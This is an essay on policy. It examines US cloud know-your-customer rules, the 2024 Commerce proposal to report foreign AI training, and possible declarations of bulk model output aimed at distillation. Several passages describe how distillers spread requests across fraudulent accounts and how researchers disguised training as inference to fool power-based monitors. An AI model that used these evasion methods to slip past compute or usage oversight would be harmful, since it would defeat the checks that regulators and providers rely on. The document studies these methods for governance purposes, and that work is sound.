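# Cloud customer-identification and foreign-user reporting rules as a basis for declaring large-scale AI generation

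## Customer identification, training reports and generation declarations

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to identify its customers and check what they say about themselves, both before and while serving them. Banks have worked under such rules for decades. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed similar rules for cloud providers. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) would require providers to identify their foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trains a large artificial intelligence (AI) model that could help with cyberattacks.

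That proposal concerned people who rent computers. A company can also benefit from AI without renting any, by sending requests to somebody else's model and keeping the answers. A large enough collection of answers is useful for building a rival model. A *generation declaration* would be a report to an authority that a model has produced more than a set amount of output for one customer. As of December 2026, it is only an idea, and no known law requires one.

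### KYC in banking

The US version began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress later widened through the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. According to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), a bank must now run a customer identification program, examine riskier customers more closely, and identify the individuals who really own or control a corporate customer (its "beneficial owners"). It must also monitor accounts over time, and report suspicious activity and any customer who moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Regulators did not enforce the cash-reporting rule between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. Evasion also rose, as customers split their cash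 across accounts and days to stay under $10,000. Congress then made this practice, called structuring, a crime in itself. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022.

Egan and Heim wanted to extend this system to companies that rent out computing power, but only for the handful of customers training models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They set aside *inference*, running a finished model to get outputs from it. The Commerce Department drew the banking parallel more loosely. In the press release for its proposal, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security said that other industries already have similar KYC duties.

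### Renting a computer and buying a model's answers

The standard terms for cloud services come from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processing, storage or networks and can run any software on them, including the operating system. With platform as a service, the customer runs their own applications but does not control the operating system. With software as a service, the customer uses a web browser or program interface to access an application that the provider runs.

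A customer who rents a thousand AI chips as IaaS can use them to train a model, simulate the weather or run a model downloaded from the internet. Buying access to a model through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program sends requests to another, only lets the customer send requests and receive outputs. API access therefore fits Mell and Grance's description of software as a service fairly well, although they wrote it years before anyone sold access to large language models.

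The distinction matters legally because the 2024 proposal defines an IaaS product as one on which the customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined". A model that the provider has chosen and installed looks like predefined software. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the fullest academic case for using cloud providers as a checkpoint, draws the same line. It excludes services that offer ready-made models, but adds in a footnote that the same methods could help regulate them. The same company often sells both kinds of product. Amazon and Google both rent out chips and sell access to models, including other developers' models, so one firm may have different duties for two items on the same customer's bill.

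The two kinds of seller also know different things. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small cloud providers and interviewed people in the industry. A cloud provider typically holds a customer's name, billing address, card details and IP addresses (the network addresses from which the customer connects), much of which a determined customer can fake. It also knows what hardware the customer ordered and for how many hours, which is nearly impossible to fake because the bill depends on it. It can measure power use and the traffic between machines, but it normally cannot look at the customer's code or data, because providers deliberately design their services that way. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably use these outside signs to tell large-scale training from large-scale inference and to estimate the number of calculations. But some of the signs are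 weak. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rejects one popular candidate, the numerical precision of the calculations, because developers now train at low precision as well.

A model provider can observe generation more directly, because every prompt and answer passes through its systems. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four count the usage of each request in *tokens*, the units of text (often a few characters long) in which they also bill. They can also trace requests to accounts, but they may not keep the text for long. OpenAI holds its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offers some customers an arrangement under which it keeps nothing.

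Ansari notes that tying a request to an account falls short of full KYC, since the name on the account may not belong to whoever is paying for the work. The provider also cannot see what the customer does with the answer. The customer may read it, show it to shoppers on a website, or train a model on it.

### Distillation

*Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For example, a company with a mediocre model might send a million mathematics problems to a strong model through an API, then train its own model to produce solutions like the ones it receives. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's skill, and the company avoids much of the work of writing good solutions or learning by trial and error how to get a model to find them. Experiments do this on a much smaller scale. *DistillGuard* (2026), which tested defenses against distillation,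 fine-tuned a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to 10,000 prompts. The strong model can also grade the weaker model's attempts or write practice tasks for it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method that AI companies apply to their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to competitors who distill someone else's model in violation of the terms of service.

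Some made-up but reasonable numbers show why rules about training would tend to miss such an order. If each of the million solutions runs to 1,000 tokens, the whole order is a billion tokens. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, it costs $20,000, an unremarkable bill for a software company. The training that follows is also small. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per token for each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), so one pass over a billion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model takes roughly 6 × 10²⁰ calculations. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for training at 10²⁶, more than 150,000 times as many. The company's original model may have taken far more computation to train, and a rule might catch it at that stage. But the step that transfers the skill takes little computation by comparison,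 and the strong model's developer did the heavy computation behind it earlier.

The purchase also looks ordinary. A retailer translating its catalog or a law firm sorting old contracts might send a million requests in a week. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt anybody might write, which tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. The prompt becomes suspicious only when variations on it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. In February 2026, the company accused three Chinese AI laboratories of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which one busy programmer could easily reach.

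### What a declaration would add

The rules that governments have written or drafted so far are based on AI training or chip capacity, not on how much output a model generates. Ansari found that the EU's AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code of practice all base their duties on the computing power used in training, and none on inference. A draft House bill in the U.S. Congress (2026) would require cloud companies to determine whether certain foreign entities are using US data centers to train AI models. The newest US export control, in force since November 19, 2026, depends on how much chip capacity a data center provides to companies from China and other listed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company could buy a trillion tokens of text without triggering any of these rules.

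The best argument for declarations is probably that no single provider can see a buyer's total usage. A buyer who takes 100 million tokens from each of ten providers is a mid-sized customer to each, but an authority receiving all ten reports could add them up and identify a large one. However, nearly all bulk generation is presumably ordinary business, and a token count doesn't show what the text is for. Including samples of the prompts would help but reduce privacy, and Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users much more than monitoring training runs does. *DistillGuard* covers three defenses that providers can use without any report: paraphrasing the answers, inserting occasional wrong ones, and removing the reasoning. Honest customers would also receive the wrong answers. A declaration seems more useful as a lead for investigators than as evidence of wrongdoing,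 which is also roughly how a bank's cash reports work.

Any reporting rule, for cash or for computing, has five parts. The table sets the bank's cash report beside an illustrative generation declaration.

| Part of the rule | Cash report by a US bank (law) | Generation declaration (illustration only) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The bank | The company that runs the model |
| About whom | The person handling the cash and anyone they act for | The account holder and whoever owns or controls it |
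| What triggers the report | More than $10,000 in cash in one day | More than, say, one billion output tokens in a month |
| What it contains | Identities, amount, date | Identities, model used, token count, stated purpose |
| Who checks it | FinCEN and the bank's supervisors | An agency with access to the provider's records |

Heim and colleagues suggest that when heavy users state that they are not training models, cloud providers could watch them for signs that the statement is false. A generation declaration could divide the work in a similar way, with the customer stating the purpose and the provider supplying the count. The provider would find the customer's stated purpose harder to check, because the training would happen somewhere else.

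Structuring becomes a problem again when deciding whom the reports should cover. If the company in the example spreads its billion tokens over 1,000 accounts, each account uses a million and none comes near the threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises inspectors to assume that all the customers of a cloud provider may be working for a single actor, who can divide a job among them or run it in stages. A rule that counts by account would therefore miss the people it is most important to find. To count by customer, the provider needs KYC to know which accounts belong together.

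The trigger is technically the easiest part. Ansari rates per-request token counting as deployable now and expects that providers could comply quickly with an order to do it. It is less clear whether tokens are the right thing to count. A worked solution may run to thousands of tokens while a grade takes two or three, so a company using a strong model as a grader could stay far below a threshold that a translation business crosses every day. Token counting would also miss a customer who rents chips and generates any amount of text on them with a freely downloadable model, because the cloud provider will see only chip-hours.

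For now, checking declarations would depend on the providers' own records. Cryptographic methods can let an outsider confirm which model produced an output, but none of the four companies in Ansari's comparison offers them through its API, and Ansari estimates that this is two to three years away. Ansari also warns that the mechanisms that look ready are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has only modest skills. US model developers would probably cooperate, since they complain loudly about distillation, but their most determined customers are much more skilled than that.

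Whether any of this could work depends first on whether Congress or the Commerce Department could extend rules written for rented computers to bulk generation through an API. The 2024 proposal depends on a definition that seems to leave hosted models out. It also depends on whether false or intermediate customers would make the declarations unreliable. A shell company, which is registered but does little or no business of its own, can open the account. A reseller can buy access in bulk and pass it on to people the model provider never deals with. In either case, the provider could report every number accurately but name the wrong customer.

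## The customer identification rule proposed for cloud providers in 2024

The 2024 proposed rule started as a measure against hackers. On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. The order, which does not mention AI, told the Commerce Department to propose KYC rules for US companies that sell IaaS. According to the order, foreign hackers were renting US servers, attacking from them, then moving to new servers and destroying the evidence before investigators could obtain records through legal process. Foreign resellers helped them stay hidden. *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien* (2021) called this a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

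The order relies mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate transactions involving foreign interests during a declared emergency. In this case, the emergency is the one President Obama declared over cyberattacks in April 2015. The department had 180 days, until July 2021, to propose rules. It instead requested comments that September, received 21, and published a proposal on January 29, 2024. By then, President Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, had also told the department to require cloud providers to report foreign customers who train certain large models and to ensure that their foreign resellers check their customers' identities. The 2024 proposal covered the requirements of both orders.

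### Checking a foreign customer

Section 7.302 of the proposal would require US cloud companies to have a written Customer Identification Program (CIP), which they would first use to determine whether each customer and its beneficial owners are US or foreign. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined beneficial owners as individuals who exercise substantial control over a customer or who own or control at least 25 percent of it.

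Since the studio is foreign, the cloud company would have to collect its legal and trading names, its business address, the country whose law it is organized under, the places from which it will use the servers, and the names of its beneficial owners. It would also have to collect an email address, a telephone number, and the means and source of payment, including the card number or cryptocurrency wallet. Whenever somebody used or administered the account, the company would log the IP address, date and time. The 2021 order had also included national identification numbers, but the department dropped them because it concluded from public feedback that checking them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary for verifying identity.

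The company would then have to verify what the studio told it, using documents, other methods, or both. The proposal requires each provider to form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", but lets it decide how, depending on its size, products and risks. The CIP must state what happens if the checks fail, including when the provider refuses the account, what the customer may do while checking continues, and when the provider closes the account. A provider could apparently let a customer it has not identified use the servers for a while, under restrictions or closer monitoring. The department asked for comments on whether to allow this.

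The provider would have to keep the records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. It would also have to recheck customers' information periodically and require them to report new beneficial owners.

Providers would keep most of this information on hand for law enforcement and give it to the government only on request. Under § 7.304, the department would receive a yearly certification of the program, covering the tools the provider uses to verify customers and detect malicious activity, the number of customers, a list of foreign resellers, and the number of accounts held by foreign customers it has not verified. For each unverified customer, the provider would state when it opened the account, what it is doing to verify the customer, and when it will cut off access if verification keeps failing. The department could demand a copy of the CIP within ten days and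 request an audit, but the Vietnamese studio's name would ordinarily stay with the cloud company.

Banks send the customer's name to the Treasury with every cash report, but the 2024 proposed rule would make cloud providers routinely send customers' identities to the Commerce Department only in the separate report on foreign AI training (§ 7.308). A customer identification program (CIP) would therefore supply the verified name for a declaration of AI generation, but lawmakers would still have to create the duty to file the declaration.

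### Who falls outside

Once a provider had established that a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the rule would no longer apply to the account. It would apply again if the customer added a foreign beneficial owner or resold part of the account to a foreigner. "US person" covers citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law and anyone located in the United States. The rule would still cover a Delaware company whose sole owner lives in Shanghai and is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, because its beneficial owner is foreign. If that owner moved to Boston, the rule would seem to stop applying, whatever the owner's nationality. The provider would have to be able to identify the owners, and shell companies are used partly to hide them.

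The proposal also leaves out foreign subsidiaries of US providers. Several commenters had asked for this exclusion in 2021, arguing that the order was about US products and that covering subsidiaries would go beyond it. Foreign branches remain covered because a branch is legally part of the US company. The studio in Vietnam could face different checks depending on whether it contracts with a US cloud company or with that company's subsidiary in Singapore. A subsidiary that sells time on its parent's servers might count as a foreign reseller instead, but the department did not discuss that case.

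The proposed definition covers a comparatively wide range of products, including free trials, shares of a machine and whole machines. The department also listed content delivery networks (which keep copies of websites close to their visitors), proxy services (which relay a user's traffic through another machine) and domain name resolution (which turns a web address into a numerical one). It excluded domain name registration. It is less clear whether the definition could include API access.

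### Resellers

The department treats a reseller in the United States as a provider in its own right, with its own CIP, although the reseller may agree with the original provider to adopt that company's program. A foreign reseller is harder for US regulators to reach, so § 7.303 works through the US company that supplies it. The provider would have to:

- supply only foreign resellers that have a written CIP meeting the same standards for identification, records and periodic review;
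- notify the department before supplying a new foreign reseller, and file a certification for each one every year;
- hand over a reseller's CIP within ten calendar days of a request from the department;
- take steps to close the reseller's account on evidence that the reseller is not running its CIP or is making no good-faith effort to prevent malicious use, and report any suspected malicious activity;
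- end the relationship within 30 calendar days if it knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, or if continuing would otherwise increase the risk.

It isn't entirely clear when the 30 days begin. In its introduction to the proposal, the department appears to count from when the provider receives evidence of a failure, while the rule text ties the deadline to the provider knowing that the reseller has not corrected it. The second reading gives a reseller more time to promise improvements.

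These duties are fairly strong on paper, but if the Vietnamese studio bought its servers through a reseller in Singapore, the US provider would hold only the reseller's written procedures and some statistics. The studio's name, address and payment details would normally stay in Singapore, and US investigators would need help from the reseller or the Singaporean authorities to get them. The department listed this among the problems it wanted to solve, since foreign resellers "might not track identity" and might hinder investigators who seek it by legal process. The rule would make a record more likely to exist but would not bring it within reach of a US court.

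The records would probably stay with resellers, because a reseller's customer list is one of its most valuable assets, and handing it to the supplier would make it easier for the supplier to sell to those customers directly. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association of cloud, hosting and domain name companies, made this point in its comments.

The duties also work only for resellers the provider knows about. A customer that resells half its capacity without telling the provider meets the definition of a reseller, but the provider has no reason to ask it for a CIP. The proposal also has no separate procedure for a reseller that buys from another reseller, although the 2021 order had referred to "sub-lessees". The coalition asked the department to limit reseller accounts to purchases made for resale with the provider's express authorization. This would spare ordinary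 companies that build a product on rented servers and don't realize they might count as resellers. It would also exclude unauthorized resellers, who are the most likely to be hiding a customer.

### Exemptions, special measures and penalties

Under § 7.306, a provider could be exempt from the CIP requirements if it ran an approved Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. The provider would watch for "red flags", such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity or warnings from victims, and respond by contacting the customer, closing the account or calling the police. Its board or a senior manager would have to approve the program. The Secretary of Commerce would decide on the exemption after consulting the heads of defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence, and could revoke it at any time. Joining an industry consortium on abuse detection and voluntarily helping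 investigators would count in the provider's favor.

An exempt provider would still have to identify and report foreign customers' training of large models, but without the customer identification program meant to establish which customers are foreign. The coalition complained instead that the exemption would be more burdensome than the requirement. It pointed out that a provider would have to collect identity documents to look for suspicious ones, and that the department gave no timetable for its decisions.

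Still, watching behavior may suit model providers, who handle every prompt and answer, better than it suits cloud companies.

Section 7.307 would let the Secretary impose one of two "special measures". The first would ban or put conditions on accounts for people in a particular country, if a significant number of people there offer or obtain US IaaS for malicious cyber activity. The second would do the same for accounts of a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Before acting, the Secretary would have to consult other departments and consider, among other things, whether hackers in the country buy through resellers, whether that country has a legal assistance treaty with the United States, and how much the measure would harm US providers and legitimate customers. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it.

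Under a countrywide measure, the Vietnamese studio could lose its servers because of what other people in Vietnam had done. The measure would also be slow. In the department's introduction, a determination takes effect 30 days after publication, while the rule text gives providers at least 180 days before they have to act. Either delay would give hackers ample time to move to replacement servers, which the department says they do quickly. The trigger is activity that attacks the security of computers or information, which does not obviously include buying a great deal of model output.

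The maximum civil penalty for a violation is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

### What it would cost

The department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure covers a core group of cloud providers. The higher figure adds all 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau classed as telecommunications resellers in 2020, though the department conceded that most of them probably do not resell IaaS. The coalition thought this was the wrong category. The category for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting contains more than 17,000 entities.

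The department estimated that the rule would cost industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The low end spreads one-time costs over ten years at a 3 percent discount rate and the high end uses 7 percent, but the tables in the Federal Register (2024) allow a consistent comparison at 7 percent.

| Yearly cost to US providers | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
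| Developing a CIP | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Running the CIP | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the CIP | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Annual certifications | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Processing reports from and on foreign resellers and customers | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

The high estimate of total cost is more than 600 times the low one, so the estimate is imprecise. The cost of running the customer identification program (CIP) depends on two assumptions. The first is that checking a new account takes 20 minutes of an operations manager's time, or about $39, and the second is that each firm opens between 100 and 1,000 relevant accounts a year. The low figure of $77,880 assumes that 20 firms check 100 accounts each, or 2,000 new foreign accounts a year for the entire US cloud industry, which can't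 be right for a market that includes Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

The coalition cited much higher figures from a 2022 survey, in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each KYC review and took 31 to 210 days to finish one. These figures are probably too high for a typical cloud account, because a bank's review of a corporate client takes more work than the check the department envisioned. But 20 minutes also seems too short for finding out who owns at least 25 percent of a foreign company, which cloud providers rarely ask about now. One coalition member estimated that a small provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up a CIP.

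The department said it lacked the data to put a monetary value on the rule's benefits. It estimated the cost of the government's review work at $409,200, enough to pay for about 4,000 staff hours, or two full-time employees. That figure is questionable, because the inputs printed beside it (500 notifications, two staff members, ten hours each, $102.30 an hour) multiply to $1,023,000. Two people could read some certifications, but they could not check whether hundreds of providers and their foreign resellers were identifying their customers. An office receiving generation declarations would have the same problem and far more documents to review.

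### Supporters and critics

The 21 comments from 2021 shaped the proposal a good deal, as the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged when it went through them.

| Issue | Comments in 2021 | The department's answer in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies to cover | Many wanted the broadest possible reading; others wanted to spare companies that sell only platforms or finished software | Kept the order's definition of IaaS and read it broadly |
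| Foreign subsidiaries | Leave them out | Left them out |
| How to check customers | Let providers adapt their checks to their risks | Agreed, but set a minimum list of data |
| Exemptions | Some wanted best practices to excuse a provider from the rule; others wanted no exemptions | Offered the abuse-deterrence exemption |
| European and Californian privacy law | Keep the rule consistent with both | Argued that the laws either do not protect the data or allow its collection |
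| Special measures | Borrow from existing procedures, such as the Treasury's for sanctions | Drew on the Treasury's procedures |
| Evasion | Some thought that capable hackers would get around any identity check | Gave no direct answer |

Supporters mostly wanted the rule to apply broadly and to require providers to keep records for a long time. Many commenters also hoped it would restore law enforcement's access to information about the owners of web domains, which had become harder to get since the EU's data protection law took effect. The Motion Picture Association, whose members have an interest in finding the operators of pirate sites, argued in 2022, according to the coalition, for covering web hosts, domain registration, and even online advertising and payment services. It got part of what it wanted, since the department included content delivery networks and proxies but not domain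 registration.

Business groups did not dispute the proposal's aim. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents both cloud companies and their customers, acknowledged the national security concerns behind it. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition called the need to address cyber threats urgent but asked the department to withdraw the rule.

Its best argument is that providers would have to check US customers in practice, although the department maintained that they would not have to verify the identity of US persons. A provider can't know that a customer is a US person without checking, and the rule text exempts an account only after the provider has verified this. Since a single violation could cost $250,000 or more, a cautious company would probably ask every customer for identification. In its introduction to the rule, the department says it expects providers to collect the minimum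 data from all prospective customers, including Americans.

The privacy objection is also strongest here. People living under repressive governments use proxies and virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt and reroute their traffic, to avoid being identified. Nearly all of them are foreign persons under the proposal, so if VPNs count as proxy services, these users would have to identify themselves or lose access. The coalition argued that VPNs don't meet the department's definition because users can't run their own software on them. It also warned that providers would have to store large amounts of sensitive information for years, and that customers who disliked this would move to foreign competitors.

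The coalition's claim that the rule would not work rests largely on a September 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a body of industry executives. The committee concluded that identity checks on foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse of US infrastructure, and that demand for stolen identities and accounts would grow. It recommended developing best practices before considering KYC. However, it noted that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous study of ways to tell domestic from foreign abusers. Its conclusion is therefore an informed guess by people whose companies would bear the cost of the rule, though the department had no better evidence in the rule's favor.

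The committee and the department were also partly answering different questions. A hacker with a stolen passport will get through most identity checks, so the rule might well prevent few attacks. It could still give investigators a payment trail and a log of IP addresses that they would not otherwise have. For large-scale generation, these records probably matter more than preventing attacks. A company buying a billion tokens has to pay for them, and it needs its accounts for longer than a hacker needs a server.

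### Where the rule stands

The 2024 proposed rule is not law and is probably dormant. The comment period closed on April 29, 2024, and there is no known final rule or notice of withdrawal as of December 2026. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025.

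The export rule on remote access to chips that took effect in November 2026 is separate from the 2024 proposal and did not finalize it. Each US rulemaking has its own identifier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) links to 0694-AK50, while the 2024 proposal is 0694-AJ35, with its comments in docket DOC-2021-0007.

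One of the two executive orders behind the proposal is still in force. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 but kept his own 2021 order, Executive Order 13984. *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), an executive order he signed that June, lists Executive Order 13984 among the amendments to the 2015 cyber emergency order and makes further changes without repealing Executive Order 13984. The 2021 order required the department to propose rules within 180 days but set no deadline for finishing them, so the department can leave the proposal unfinished indefinitely.

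If the department returned to the proposed rule, the 2021 order would still support the basic customer identification program (CIP) and the special measures. The reseller provisions would have weaker legal support, because the department took the duty to police foreign resellers from Biden's order, which has been revoked. It could perhaps rebuild that duty on the 2021 order's mention of sub-lessees. The training report was also based on Biden's order.

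## The proposed report on foreign training of large models

The training report is the part of the 2024 proposed rule that most resembles a generation declaration. Under § 7.308, a US cloud provider would have to tell the Commerce Department the name of any foreign customer whose dealings with it could lead to the training of certain large AI models. The report would cover the use of computing power, not the purchase of a model's output.

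### Filing a report

Under the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), the cloud provider would file the report, and the customer would have no duty to tell the government anything. Suppose a company in Jakarta signs a contract on March 1 to train a qualifying model on a US provider's chips. The provider would have 15 calendar days to report, until March 16. If the company bought through a reseller in Singapore, the reseller would have the same 15 days to report to the US provider, which would then have to file with the department within 30 days of the transaction, by March 31.

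The report first identifies the customer, using much the same information as the CIP collects, and names the ultimate beneficial owner. It then describes the training run, including the estimated number of calculations, the expected start and finish dates, the type of AI chip, and the measures protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers inside it). It also lists any unauthorized access to model weights or source code in the past four years. The provider must certify that the report is true, correct and complete, although it would presumably have to rely on the customer for the security history.

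The list does not expressly include the model's training data. The department could still ask about it, because § 7.308 allows follow-up questions about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". A question about whether the training data came from another company's model would seem to fall within that scope, and the provider would have 15 days to answer.

A provider might not learn until later that a training run must be reported. In one of the department's examples, a US company agrees to train a fairly modest model for a foreign client, then changes the training or discovers something new about the model's abilities. The deal becomes reportable once the company has reason to believe that the model will qualify. If a provider discovers that a run qualified from the start, the most sensible reading is that its 15 days to report begin with the discovery. It would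 also have 15 days to correct a report that it finds was inaccurate.

The deadlines for resellers don't quite fit this, which looks like a drafting mistake. If the Singapore reseller discovered on April 20 that the Jakarta company had lied in March, it would have until May 5 to tell the US provider. But the provider's 30 days run from the transaction, so its own deadline would have passed on March 31.

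A provider that found a reseller breaking the reporting rules would first have to ask for written confirmation and evidence that the reseller had fixed the problem. If the reseller still did not comply, the provider would have to suspend supply until it received adequate assurances.

Section 7.308 would not stop anyone from training a model, because it has no waiting period and a provider could keep serving the customer after filing the report. As Heim and colleagues pointed out in March 2024, no explicit authority then required cloud providers to halt a foreign customer's training because someone might misuse the model later.

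### Which models count

A transaction would trigger the report if it led, or could lead, to the training of a large AI model whose abilities "could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". These abilities include finding software vulnerabilities, remotely controlling an attack, social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) and generating disinformation. Almost any modern chatbot could help with the last two.

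The model must also meet one of two technical conditions. The first is that it is a dual-use foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk. A model can meet this definition even if safeguards prevent users from reaching the dangerous abilities. The second is that it has unspecified "technical parameters of concern".

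Separate interpretive rules would define which models count. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the conditions might include a threshold for the computing power used in pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a large dataset. Executive Order 14110 had used a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. The department could adjust such a threshold as technology changed without rewriting § 7.308. However, companies commenting in 2024 had to assess a reporting duty without knowing which models it would cover, and no interpretive rule setting the conditions is known to have followed.

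### What a provider has to know

A provider would have to report a transaction only if it had "knowledge" of it, a term the department borrowed from US export rules. Knowledge includes both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something exists or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids learning the facts. A provider that rented 40,000 AI chips to a foreign AI laboratory for three months could not protect itself by declining to ask what they were for.

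It is harder to say what happens when a provider has designed its service so that it cannot see its customers' work. Cloud companies have good commercial and privacy reasons to stay out of their customers' code and data, so that design alone probably isn't willful avoidance. The department would require each provider to describe in its yearly certification the tools it uses to detect relevant training runs, but the proposal sets no minimum standard for those tools, so a provider with poor ones would know less and have less to report.

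The department's explanation also describes a stricter test than the rule text. Under that test, a provider breaks the rule if it fails to report a transaction it "knows or should know" about, and "should know" could cover simple carelessness. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for suggested red flags that would create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model, and a good list might have resolved much of this uncertainty.

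### What rented chips reveal

Billing records are the best evidence of a training run's size. Heim and colleagues calculated that a run of 10²⁶ operations would need around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, running at 34 percent of their top speed. That chip count seems somewhat high, because at the H100's rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same assumptions give about 38,000 chips. A cloud provider would still notice an order of that size.

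Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall either far below such a threshold or well above it, and suggested warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 percent of it. But chip-hours only set an upper limit on the size of any single training run. Developers also experiment before and during training, so the total computing they use could be two to four times what the training run takes.

A provider has to infer what the chips are doing from how they behave. Large-scale training tends to keep thousands of chips steadily busy, produce regular traffic between them, and exchange little data with the internet. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that used technical readings of this sort to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. They warn that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and that a 5 percent error rate may be too high for reports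 to a regulator. If 10 of 1,000 large jobs were reportable training runs, a detector with that error rate would also wrongly flag about 50 others.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured electric current directly, using a probe clamped around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples covering 17 language models, each during both training and inference, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. It distinguished training mainly by a short, distinctive dip in power when the computer updates the model's parameters.

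Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. When they trained the classifier on any three of the disguises, it detected the fourth at least 99 percent of the time, except when the fourth mixed ordinary inference with updates to a small add-on to the model. The classifier detected that disguise between 48 and 88 percent of the time, and adding a rule to detect the power dip raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

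These results are encouraging for detecting training, but they come from one chip, not a cluster of thousands. Gargiulo and Kulp worried about an operator who controls the hardware and could falsify its built-in sensors. Under § 7.308, the provider owns the hardware and it is the customer who has a motive to conceal training, so installing an independent probe should be easier.

Readings for a whole data center seem much less reliable. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three detection rules on modeled power readings, including a load in which inference requests arrived in regular waves about once a second. All three classified it as training every time. A company that rents chips to generate text in large, regular batches could therefore appear to be training a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests that traffic between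 chips within a server is unlikely to help, because both training and inference can spread work across them.

Another approach, which Heim and colleagues suggested for large jobs, is to ask the customer what it is doing and check the answer. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores a technical version of this, using both a classifier that learns from labeled examples of training and a detector built only from examples of the declared type of work. The detector might suit a customer who rents chips and declares that it only generates text, since the provider would not need examples of every way to disguise training. It would not help a company selling access to its own model, which already knows that its chips are running inference and needs to know what happens to the model's answers.

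### Training on bought answers

The proposal defines training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". The source of the data does not matter, so distillation, which trains a model on another model's output, counts as training. Generating that output is not training, because the model producing it does not learn from doing so. If a foreign company bought a billion tokens of worked solutions from a US model, § 7.308 would become relevant only when the company trained on them, and only if it used computers covered by the rule. If it trained on its own chips in China, no US cloud provider would have anything to report.

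Even a small distillation step might be reportable if it runs on rented US chips. Under the January proposal, reporting depends on the kind of model the customer is training, not only on the computing power used in the latest step. The department suggested it might define covered models by the computing power used in pre-training. If it had, fine-tuning an already qualifying model on a billion bought tokens would seem to count, even though the extra training might take only 6 × 10²⁰ calculations. The report would give the department that number but would not necessarily reveal where the tokens came from.

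A more aggressive reading of § 7.308 could cover sales of model outputs. The section applies to transactions that "could result" in training, and the proposal defines a transaction as any transfer of value, including payment for a service. Amazon and Google sell model outputs as well as computing power. If either had reason to believe that a foreign customer was buying outputs to train a qualifying model, the sale could be covered.

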